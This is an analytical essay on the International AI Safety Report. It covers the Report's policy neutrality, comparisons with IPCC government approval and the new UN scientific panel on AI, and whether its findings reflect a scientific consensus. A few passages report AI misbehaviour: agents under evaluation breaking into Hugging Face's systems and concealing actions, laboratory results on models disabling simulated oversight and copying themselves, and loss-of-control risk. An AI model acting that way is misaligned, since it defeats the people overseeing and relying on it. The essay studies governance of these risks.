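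The balance between the risks of acting early and the risks of waiting also changed between editions. In January 2025 Bengio wrote that premature measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible". The 2026 introduction says early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful", and the executive summary no longer warns that mitigation could become impossible. In the earlier formula, *C* has gone up and *L* has gone down, and the passage doesn't explain either change. A government that disliked regulation would prefer the newer wording, but an editor might also prefer it for brevity.

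The text starts to give advice when it turns to what would help. In January Bengio wrote that early warning systems and risk management frameworks "may reduce this dilemma", and noted that some of them require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. This comes close to endorsing a type of policy. The 2026 executive summary is more cautious. At the same point, it mentions only the Report itself as a help, because it brings together what is known and identifies the gaps.

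Stephen Casper, who helped write both full reports, has answered much more directly elsewhere. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They point to earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. In their view, AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 goals toward this aim and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. All seven had nominees on the panel in January 2025.

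Rules that mainly produce evidence make the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long less severe. They usually do less harm than restrictions if the risk turns out not to be real, and they leave the government better informed for its next decision. Presenting only the two original choices therefore leaves out the option that one of the Report's own writers prefers. Later in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce such rules, but they do not present them as an answer to the dilemma.

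### Layered safeguards

One news article about the launch of the 2026 edition said the Report "recommends" stacking several safety measures, so that one can catch what another misses. The Report calls this "defence-in-depth" but does not tell anyone to adopt it. The section explaining the approach states that it is descriptive and that policy recommendations are outside its scope.

The report's main claim about safeguards is that each has flaws but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection". This is a factual claim and could turn out to be wrong. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three. But if the same trick defeats all of them, 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard. The report specifies independent layers and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing. Experiments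 are needed to test whether real AI safeguards are that independent, and the same chapter acknowledges that evidence on how well risk management works in practice is limited.

A description of layered safeguards becomes advice when it includes the judgement that the extra protection is worth the drawbacks. Content filters need additional computing power, and stronger safeguards can make a system less useful. The edition mentions both drawbacks in the chapter, but the executive summary's heading, "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management", mentions only the benefit. A later section adds that layering "may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes". Anyone who wants to prevent those outcomes will read this as advice. The article was therefore nearly right about the effect of the wording, although it was wrong about the wording itself.

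The section on open-weight models contains a plain recommendation. Bengio and colleagues write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of these models "should not release models without evaluating risks", and they call for additional testing beyond the methods used for closed models. A government that agreed would have an obvious reason to check whether companies were complying, even if this is arguably advice to companies rather than a policy recommendation.

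The nominating governments disagree about open-weight models, so this sentence was a likely target for objections. Nominees checking the draft for anything that resembled a recommendation would easily have found it. Either nobody objected, or Bengio kept the sentence despite objections.

### Can the Report say that a policy failed?

Neutrality is harder to maintain when the evidence shows that a government's policy has not worked. Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, argues in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) that the IPCC cannot stay neutral about such evidence because government representatives must approve its summaries. He thinks governments tolerate criticism of their plans, which are always changing, but not of policies they have already carried out.

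Tol gives four examples. The scenarios the IPCC uses assume economic growth everywhere and no wars, partly, in Tol's view, because governments are unwilling to accept a forecast of their own failure. The IPCC has avoided research suggesting that official emission targets are stricter than a cost-benefit comparison would justify. In 2014, government representatives reviewing a draft summary cut its explanation of why two decades of negotiations over binding targets had been likely to fail, although negotiators abandoned binding targets within months. The most recent assessment largely left out studies of how climate policies had performed, such as one finding that 70% of households that bought a subsidised electric car would have bought it without the subsidy.

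The 2014 example is the most convincing, because readers could compare a draft with the published text. The others are easier to dispute. Tol's own research is part of the literature he says the IPCC neglected, and he blames the scenarios partly on a shortage of economists. He also notes that the full chapters contain plenty of controversial material, though far fewer people read them than the summaries.

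The events of 2014 could not happen to the Report in the same way, because Bengio could have kept the disputed passage. But Tol also describes how a subject was excluded without any approval step. After disputes over economics in the 1990s, he writes, the IPCC reorganised its work so that none of its three working groups was responsible for weighing the costs of climate policy against its benefits. Policy neutrality could similarly exclude evaluations of AI laws, because a finding that a law has failed sounds much like advice to repeal it.

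The 2026 edition includes some criticism of existing policy. Bengio and colleagues warn that new techniques may undermine rules that identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. But they attribute these rules to "some current governance approaches" and do not mention at that point that the EU, which has a nominee on the panel, is a prominent user of them. Tol would expect this, since he thinks governments mind criticism much less when it could apply to someone else. The edition is more direct about companies, and cites a study that found they had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

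### Protection from governments, or a concession to them?

The rule against policy recommendations does little by itself to keep governments from distorting findings. It removes one reason to object, but a government may dislike a finding because of what readers will conclude from it. The trade official wanted to change "probably" to "may" even though nobody had recommended anything. The IPCC also has a motto that it is never "policy prescriptive", but if Tol is right, governments still cut inconvenient findings. The Chair's final say over the wording does much more to protect the Report's findings.

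Whether the rule is a concession depends partly on who wanted it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) shows that the rule came with the original commission, so governments did not have to win it from the writers later. However, Bengio and his co-authors had suggested the IPCC's approach earlier that year. Bengio also argues for particular policies outside the Report, so the rule does not silence him. If the scientists wanted the rule too, governments gained it without the scientists giving up much.

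How the writers interpret the rule matters more. They keep the Report useful to countries that disagree by not choosing between policies. But if they also avoid examining the effects of policies, this mainly benefits the governments responsible for those policies. Paragraph 11 does not rule out such analysis, and paragraph 6 calls for relevant socio-economic evidence. In January 2025, Bengio went further than the rule required by leaving out how different approaches to regulation might affect the speed of AI development. The 2026 edition does explain how policy decisions shape that development.

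Bengio and colleagues write that it is too early to assess in detail the effects of the new AI laws in the EU, South Korea and California. That was fair in February 2026, when some of the requirements were only weeks or months old. If a 2029 edition still does not address whether those laws worked, its neutrality will look much more like a concession.

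## What does government approval do to other scientific reports?

Like the Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes no policy recommendations. But the IPCC requires government approval, which the Report does not, and more than thirty years of climate assessments show how that approval affects a scientific text.

### How governments approve a summary

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it (mitigation). In each assessment, every group publishes a full report, often more than a thousand pages long, and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. Scientists write both documents using published research. Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts.

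The IPCC's 195 member governments accept the full report without debating its sentences. They approve the summary line by line, in a session that usually lasts about a week. Delegates see each sentence on a screen and can object or propose changes, and the scientists reply. If a dispute continues, a smaller "contact group" of interested delegations tries to agree on new wording. A sentence passes only when no government still objects. Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes five to seven years.

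The scientists also have some power in these sessions, because the summary has to agree with the full report and they can refuse a change that the chapters contradict. Suppose a session were reviewing the sentence "AI will probably displace many clerical workers within five years." The trade official from the earlier example could not make the scientists write that the jobs were safe, but could keep objecting until everyone else, late on the last night, agreed to drop the sentence. Governments can therefore remove a true statement much more easily than they can insert a false one, so the main effects of approval are likely to be omissions.

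### What the approval sessions changed

Katharine Mach and three colleagues studied these sessions in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). They compared successive drafts of summaries from the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014. The summaries grew by roughly a sixth to a half during approval, as governments asked for examples, clarifications and qualifications.

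This is evidence against the idea that approval mostly removes content from a text. But a text can get longer while its claims get weaker, as the sentence about clerical workers would if delegates added "in some countries and under certain assumptions". Mach and one co-author, Christopher Field, had also helped to run the working group on impacts, so they had a stake in the process they were assessing.

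A summary can also grow longer during approval and still lose its most contentious passages, as the IPCC's summary on climate mitigation did. The draft that governments met to approve in Berlin in April 2014 included figures that grouped countries by income. These showed emissions growing quickly in upper-middle-income countries, including China. The 1992 climate treaty had given developed countries heavier obligations than developing ones, and a new grouping could have become an argument for changing that. Some governments objected, and the figures were removed from the summary but stayed in the longer documents behind it.

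The scientists disagreed about how bad this was, and *Science* published several of their responses in July 2014. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who had worked on the figures, regretted the loss and wanted researchers to develop better ways of categorising countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that choosing how to present such data itself has political implications, so the episode was not simply one of politicians censoring neutral facts.

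A hypothetical example supports the argument made by Dubash and his co-authors. Suppose country A's emissions double from 4 to 8 units while country B's stay at 6, and A has four times as many people. A is then responsible for all the growth, but each person in B still emits three times as much as each person in A. Both statements are true, so a summary that printed only one would favour one side. Printing both would have been the better remedy in Berlin, but omitting both was easier under the unanimity rule.

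Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described heavier cuts in an open letter after the same session. A contact group cut almost 75% of the text in the summary's section on that subject, and an objection from one or two countries was sometimes enough to remove a sentence. Tol also appears to have criticised the cuts to this section.

Under the earlier formula for unanimity, 100 governments would remove three-quarters of a text if each objected to only 1.4% of its sentences. The formula assumes that governments object at random, but the delegates in Berlin concentrated on the section about their own negotiations, which is why the summary as a whole lost a much smaller share of its text than that section did.

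### Scientists' own caution

Government approval cannot explain all the caution in climate reports. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues, examined how earlier projections had turned out. It found that scientists had underestimated some important aspects of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science, and that overestimates were less common. Its case studies included Arctic ozone loss and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

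Brysse and her co-authors suggest that the cause is scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who raises a false alarm may suffer more professionally than one who misses a real danger. The cause may also be partly technical. In 2007 the IPCC's numerical range for future sea-level rise left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow much faster, because the models of the time could not represent it well. Omitting a number that nobody can calculate is reasonable, but it treats that number as zero, so readers of the range are likely to underestimate the danger.

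The evidence for a general bias is suggestive but not strong, because there are few projections and even well-calibrated forecasters would sometimes miss in the same direction several times in a row.

The stage at which a text becomes weaker helps to show who weakened it. Governments do not approve chapters line by line, so if a chapter is milder than the research it cites, the scientists are probably responsible. The ice-sheet omission mostly fits this pattern. If the approved summary is milder than the draft submitted to the approval session, governments are probably responsible, as with the Berlin cuts.

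This test is weakest for the draft summary, because any softening in anticipation of government objections would look like the scientists' own caution. Comparing the draft summary with the chapters would help, but summaries always leave things out, and an author can usually give an innocent reason for any particular omission.

Bengio's final say protects the Report from cuts like those in Berlin, but not from the bias that Brysse and her colleagues describe.

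### Whether approval commits governments to the findings

Defenders of approval think the cuts are worth it. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign professors, and negotiators can start from the same facts. Mach and her colleagues call this joint ownership. Pouget and colleagues also credit this political support with helping the findings reach national and international policy directly, and they think building consensus has political value of its own.

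Approving a report's summary does not necessarily lead governments to support the report or act on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it, although each had been entitled to block the summary in October. Their approval may still have limited what they could say, since they disputed how the conference should acknowledge the report rather than its findings on warming.

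Getting this commitment for the AI Report would have required giving the US a veto over the 2026 edition. If the US had used it, there would have been no approved report for the other nominating governments to commit to.

### A UN panel without the approval step

When governments set up a scientific body on AI at the UN, they left out government approval of reports, the IPCC's most distinctive feature. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) has 40 members, who write its reports themselves. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asked for one annual report and as many shorter "thematic briefs" as the members consider necessary. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they cannot cover military AI.

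This independence was contentious. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, he says the bloc wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel's members to write their own procedures. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member governments sets the procedures.

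States do control the panel's membership. The Secretary-General held an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications, and recommended 40 people after giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The General Assembly then appointed them for three years. No country can have more than two members, and UN employees cannot serve. One member, Balaraman Ravindran, was also India's nominee to the Report. He commented on other people's text on India's behalf in that role, but he serves on the UN panel as an author in a personal capacity.

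The UN General Assembly voted to appoint its artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions including a state-owned bank. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the US representative also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

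The vote came nine days after the second full edition of the Report appeared without US backing. The UN panel had not yet met, so the United States cannot have been objecting to its findings. That makes it somewhat more likely that its earlier refusal to back the Report was also about international bodies in general, not anything Bengio had written. If the vote had required unanimity, as the IPCC does for its summaries, the United States could have blocked the appointments by itself.

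At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. It covers seven areas, including human rights, the economy, the environment and child safety. These areas include several subjects that the Report dropped in 2026.

### Whether states can alter the UN panel's text

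The resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments no right to review, amend or approve a draft. The panel's *FAQ* states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel's preliminary report claims "full discretion" over the content (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the same phrase that Bengio and colleagues use for the Report. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government, as their status as UN experts requires.

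Governments can state their wishes when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly, which they must do up to twice a year. At the first briefing, on 19 June, India asked the panel to give opportunities as much attention as risks, and Russia said it expected a politically neutral text. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries and is the largest bloc at the UN, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio publicly told them it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the panel, according to an automatic record of the session (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

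The text also contains the kind of material that governments cut in Berlin. The members report that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and they warn that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture". The US and Chinese governments would be unlikely to accept both passages if they had to approve the text line by line.

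The panel's first thematic brief is an even better example. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, named OpenAI and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The brief came out on 21 September, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. A body that needed every government's agreement could hardly have produced it within a few months, and probably would not have used that wording.

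Even without governments in the process, the scientists' need to agree pulled the report towards the middle and produced something close to a lowest common denominator. At the launch in July, according to UN Transcripts, Ressa described the report as "the minimum we all agree on". She had told the General Assembly that it was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center".

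Bengio described the process differently. He said the members had agreed on a final sign-off, when anyone who strongly disagreed could have their disagreement noted at the end of the report. Nobody used this option, and nobody had a veto. The printed disclaimer supports his version, since it refers only to "broad consensus" and members were not expected to endorse every point. Probably the members could have outvoted a colleague but preferred to keep negotiating, much as the Report's Chair must, under its rules, seek consensus before using his final say.

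### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown it was independent. They point out that states appoint the members and that the UN's political calendar sets the deadlines. They consider it unclear whether governments can filter the text, as they do at the IPCC, and whether the panel sets its own agenda.

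Tucker and colleagues make a more specific complaint about money. The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector, but it does not give amounts or conditions, or publish the members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They also object that the report smooths over disagreements, though its mandate is to document them, and that its focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some prominent members.

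They want the panel to publish its methods, records of its deliberations and each member's interests, and to present competing views where members disagree. They also want a standing committee to handle conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. States should pool their donations, they argue, so that no country's money pays for a particular output. They also want the UN to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which is coordinated by a UN office with its own policy agenda.

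The point about government filtering is the weakest of these. The resolution contains no approval step, and the panel's FAQ rules out UN approval. The FAQ refers to the Geneva meeting of 6 and 7 July as still to come, so it was written before the criticism. It rules out review by "the UN", which could mean the organisation and not its member states, but no document gives the states a right of review either.

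The co-chairs had also dealt with some of the other points in June. Ressa listed continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality rules and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. Three secretariat staff who help with editing and drafting already answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University only for administration, which is a partial barrier of the kind the critics want. The preliminary report gives no such assurance about the nine rapporteurs, who come from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

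There is no sign of a direct public reply to the critics. The September press release repeats that the findings need no UN approval, which was not their main concern, and does not mention donations or individual interests. These gaps are easy to close, and both academics and the UK have asked for more openness. In February the UK's representative urged the members to publish their operating procedures, and in June the UK asked whether they would publish their methodology and how they had divided the drafting between members and non-members.

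The UK had some standing to ask, because it published the Report's rules before drafting began. The Report is the more transparent of the two in that respect, but it is little more transparent about contributors' interests.

### The three bodies compared

| | IPCC | UN panel | The Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors? | A bureau elected by governments, mostly from governments' nominations | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The Chair, whom the UK government chose |
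| Who comments on drafts? | Outside experts and governments | The members themselves; they may consult outside experts informally | Government nominees, senior advisers and outside reviewers |
| Who approves the text? | Governments, line by line for the summary and as a whole for the full report | The members | The Chair |
| Who pays? | Mainly governments, through voluntary contributions; authors are unpaid | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; the UN supplies staff | The UK government, with some staff from Mila |

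Governments have the least access to drafts at the UN panel, even though the General Assembly created it. But Bengio can keep a strong sentence in the Report more easily than at the UN, because he can overrule the Report's 32 nominees but has to persuade his 39 colleagues on the panel.

The UN panel and the Report also differ more in their funding than the row on money shows. The panel would still have three donors if Spain stopped contributing, whereas the Report depends mainly on one government.

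### One report for states and one for scientists

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work between two reports to avoid the trade-off between rigour and political support. Their paper came from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held that July.

The UN would produce the first report, working closely with its member states much as the IPCC does. It would cover benefits as well as risks, take several years and give up some scientific independence in exchange for political support. Independent academics would control the second report, which would appear at least once a year and deal only with the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions it covered, but they would have little say in the answers. The second report would in effect continue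 the existing Report, with a permanent host and more countries.

Pouget and colleagues found drawbacks in every possible host they considered. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical expertise but few members. The OECD had experience with yearly expert reports but a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, looked the most independent but had the least reliable funding. Pouget and colleagues advised against the UN, partly because running both reports could compromise the independence of the scientific one.

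Under the proposal, the UN report and the scientific report would share some advisers and joint events, and the UN could formally request the scientific report as evidence for its own. But neither report would have to wait for the other or adjust its findings to match. A dispute among governments could then delay the UN report without affecting the scientific one.

A weakness of the proposal is that if the two reports disagreed, each government could cite the one it preferred, and the milder one would have the backing of 193 states. The authors hoped that a good scientific report would be too convincing for the UN to ignore. They cited the Stern Review of 2006, a British study of the economics of climate change that influenced the UN's work without any formal link to it.

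Governments instead gave the UN a panel led by scientists. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this option because they feared it would dilute the content on AI risks and still not win the support that comes from involving states. The first fear looks exaggerated after the September brief on loss of control. The second is harder to judge so soon, though the February vote suggests that most states accept the panel and that the United States does not.

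There are now two reports led by scientists and none negotiated by governments. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. In June the UK's delegate asked the co-chairs how their work would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report. States discuss the evidence at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance after publication, when they can no longer change what was published.

A design between these extremes would let governments judge the text without giving each a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups publish findings every six months, that an expert committee draft the annual report from them, and that a separate advisory council review it. If such a review ended in a vote, the required majority would greatly affect how much of the text survived. By the earlier formula, if each of the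 193 UN members objected to 2% of sentences, only 2% of the text would survive a unanimity rule. Almost all of it would survive a two-thirds rule, because 65 governments would have to object to the same sentence to block it.

Governments do not object independently, though, and a two-thirds rule would shift power from single holdouts to blocs. The 134 developing countries that Oweke represented make up 69% of the UN's members, so they could approve or reject any sentence without any votes from Europe or North America. They do not always vote together. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the bloc, and neither supported the appointments in February. But they would be most likely to vote together on a passage about which countries are causing a problem, like the one in Berlin.

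The UN panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The resolution lets the General Assembly reconsider the panel's terms during a review of UN digital policy that begins later that year. Governments that wanted more influence in 2025 could then ask for it again and cite their objections to the published report.

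## Does the Report express a scientific consensus?

Independence from governments would not make the Report a scientific consensus. Thirty independent researchers could still share a bias, or disagree about everything important and use vague wording to hide it.

### What the editions claim about agreement

In the introduction to the May 2024 interim report, Bengio wrote that a scientific consensus on the risks of advanced AI "is still being forged", and that the report therefore often avoids confident views. He did describe broad consensus on some narrower points, for example that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

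In January 2025, the contributors said that they "continue to disagree" on major questions, but Bengio still treated consensus as a goal. In a joint foreword, the British and French ministers promised to continue the effort "to drive global scientific consensus". This is an odd promise from ministers, because agreement driven by governments would be poor evidence about AI.

The 2026 edition goes furthest. In its conclusion, Bengio and colleagues write that there is "a high degree of convergence" on core findings, and then give three:

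- AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected.
- The evidence on several risks has grown substantially.
- Techniques for managing the risks are improving but insufficient.

According to the same paragraph, contributors still disagree about how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether safeguards will be adequate. They therefore mostly agree about the past and present but disagree about the future.

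The three findings are also easy to accept. A researcher who thinks people greatly exaggerate the dangers of AI could agree that there is more evidence, since some of it is reassuring, such as the studies that found no effect on overall employment. "Many experts" could mean a third of them or nearly all. Only the finding on risk management implies that anyone should worry. The conclusion mentions no vote or survey of contributors, so readers have to trust that the convergence occurred.

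Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, has given a plausible account of how the consensus came about. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) describes a Washington seminar where Clare recalled that policymakers at first faced "not a lot of consensus" on the technical realities of AI. He said the writers have since had far more empirical evidence to rely on. If views converged because of that evidence, the consensus formed the way a scientific consensus should.

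### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that we should infer shared knowledge from a consensus only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He sets three conditions, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- The people who agree share standards of evidence and basic concepts.
- Varied lines of evidence all seem to support the conclusion.
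- The people who agree are socially diverse, including in their interests and sources of money.

Without shared concepts, people may only appear to agree. Miller gives the example of the final document of a 1994 UN conference on population. Countries with very different views could accept it partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" remained open to interpretation.

To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines that several kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies turn out to have funded every one. The evidence is still varied, but the funding is now a better explanation for the agreement than the truth of the finding. Experts may also hide their disagreements. In 1956 leading American geneticists produced a consensus report on radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they thought the public handled uncertainty badly.

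Miller does not require unanimity for a consensus. If 100 experts each independently have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will accept it about 97% of the time. A few dissenters among the Report's hundred or so contributors would therefore not disprove a consensus.

The political scientist Peter Haas offered a different test in 1992. He defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, a policy goal, beliefs about causes, and standards for judging whether a claim is valid. Haas wanted to explain why such networks influence governments, not whether they are right. Shared values help experts present a common position, but they also give them a reason to agree that has nothing to do with evidence.

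### The writing team

The writers' greatest strength is their shared standards for judging sources. In the interim report, Bengio listed criteria for a high-quality source, including that it describes its methods, discusses objections in good faith and states its limitations. Another criterion, that the source "has been influential in the scientific community", is less helpful here because it favours views that are already popular.

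The 2026 edition defines loss of control, its most disputed risk, in two ways. In the glossary, the term means that there is "no clear path to regaining control". In the section on the subject, regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". If a company spent a week with no idea how to stop an AI agent and then found a cheap method, the episode would arguably meet the first definition but not the second. Two experts could therefore give different probabilities for loss of control because they had different events in mind.

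The evidence is more varied for some topics than for others. The finding about capabilities draws on standard tests, mathematics competitions and programming tasks, among other things. There is much less evidence about loss of control, and it comes mainly from theory and laboratory studies. Two of the most striking laboratory results, on disabling simulated oversight and on self-copying, come from the same study.

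AI companies also produced some of the research on loss of control, and the Report marks company sources with an asterisk. The comparison with tobacco companies is imperfect, because AI companies often publish evidence that their own products behave badly. Such evidence is more credible than a company's claim that its product is safe, though a dramatic result can also serve as advertising for the product's capabilities.

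The team is weakest on diversity. Of the 33 writers in 2026, 31 are listed with an organisation, and only Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI in Beijing, seems to belong to one outside Europe and North America. Ten of the 33 come from organisations that work mainly on advanced AI or on extreme risks. Some of these organisations share a funder. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research have both received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has long regarded AI as a possible source of catastrophe. The writers' agreement is therefore less informative than agreement among 33 people with little in common, though this doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

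The writers only partly fit Haas's definition. They share ways of judging evidence and the aim of informing policymakers. The 2026 introduction also names a shared value, the belief that "constructive and transparent scientific discourse on AI is necessary", which hardly anyone would reject. But contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become, so they lack the shared beliefs about causes that Haas had in mind. Their disagreement probably makes them less persuasive to governments. It also makes their few points of agreement more credible, because people who disagree about so much are unlikely to agree out of habit.

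### The nominees

The nominees have the opposite strengths. They come from countries as different as Kenya, Chile, China, Israel and Saudi Arabia, so a bias common among British and American AI researchers would be a poor explanation for their agreement. But they don't share standards of evidence. An Indian professor of data science and a Turkish director general for foreign relations have no common training to help them resolve a disagreement about an experiment.

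The nominees also may not bring new evidence, since their main task is to comment on a draft. Miller discusses a similar problem raised by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Agreement among a guru's followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion unless they think critically about what they hear. The professors on the panel can check the writers' technical reasoning, but a lawyer or diplomat will often have to trust it.

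As a group, the nominees are not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, although some of them would belong to one. They have not formally agreed to anything either. Miller describes consensus as a joint commitment to let a claim stand as the group's position, which members can make without personally believing the claim. The nominees give feedback but make no such commitment, so their lack of printed objections is not a consensus.

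Miller's conditions have to hold for the same people, so the process does not meet them by combining rigorous writers with a diverse panel. A Kenyan official on the panel makes the writers' agreement more diverse only if the official can assess the evidence and has accepted the conclusion.

### The Chair as a source of bias

Bengio chooses the writers and has final say over the text. This protects the Report from governments but not from his own views, which are strong and public. In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both now senior advisers, also signed it, as did the Chinese nominee, Yi Zeng. In his essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which defends concern about AI safety, Bengio mentions that he had spent a lot of time thinking about catastrophic risks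 and that he was chairing the Report. In a talk titled *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, just before summarising the Report, he said that love for his children had led him to dedicate the rest of his life to reducing these risks.

Bengio's work at LawZero creates a more specific conflict. The non-profit is developing what he calls "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues list research on how to "disentangle agency from predictive abilities", which is essentially the same idea, among the potentially promising ways to reduce loss of control. The list includes several other approaches, and plenty of researchers would include this one. Readers of the contributor list would notice the connection only if they knew what LawZero does.

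Because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, agreement between the panel and the Report is less informative, though his role there does not obviously bias the Report. If both warn about the same risk, a minister may take one warning as independent confirmation of the other, even though Bengio had a large part in both.

The Report's tone is calmer than that of its Chair, Bengio. When the 2026 edition came out, he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that "we can't be in total denial" about risks for which evidence is appearing, and that AI was still advancing much faster than methods for managing its risks. The edition describes those methods as improving but insufficient, and balances the worrying laboratory results with evidence of the models' failures.

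In the same interview, Bengio said that the media and the public give too little attention to how companies could use AI to preserve monopolies and how politicians could use it to keep power. Yet the 2026 edition had just dropped its section on market concentration, which counts against the idea that his own concerns determined the Report's scope.

In public, it is easy to mistake the Chair's views for the Report's. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) covered Bengio's presentation of the first full report, where he warned of a harmful race between companies. A photo caption wrongly stated that the Report itself had "pushed for tighter regulations". Bengio's own posts can add to the confusion. Among his takeaways from the interim report, he wrote that society should use its power to shape AI "as soon as possible". He is entitled to that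 opinion, but a hurried reader could attribute it to all 75 experts.

### Sceptics and outside reviewers

Bengio included people who disagree with him among the Report's writers and advisers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has been a senior adviser to all three main editions, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor helped write both full reports. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and they are sceptical of scenarios in which a superintelligent system escapes control. Daron Acemoglu, another senior adviser, expects fairly modest economic effects over the next decade. By contrast, Hinton has warned repeatedly of human extinction, and Tom Davidson, one of the 2026 writers, studies how AI could drastically accelerate its own development.

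In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. That is honest if the evidence cannot narrow the range, but it makes agreement easy, because nobody has a reason to object to a forecast that includes nearly every outcome. Scientists can reach this kind of lowest common denominator without any government involvement.

The edition also has a new section on making society more resilient to AI, an approach that Narayanan and Kapoor favour in their essay. Their involvement may have influenced this addition, although resilience has many other supporters.

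Outside review widened the range of opinion further. The 2026 edition credits 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and 71 individual reviewers. The individuals include Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement on extinction, and Stella Biderman, a prominent advocate of open AI research. However, five of the civil society organisations also employ one of the writers, so not all of the review came from outside.

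The lists still leave out the best-known people at both extremes. None of the three main editions credits Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and dismisses fears of extinction, or the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks such fears distract from present harms. The editions also don't credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. These people may have declined invitations or never received any.

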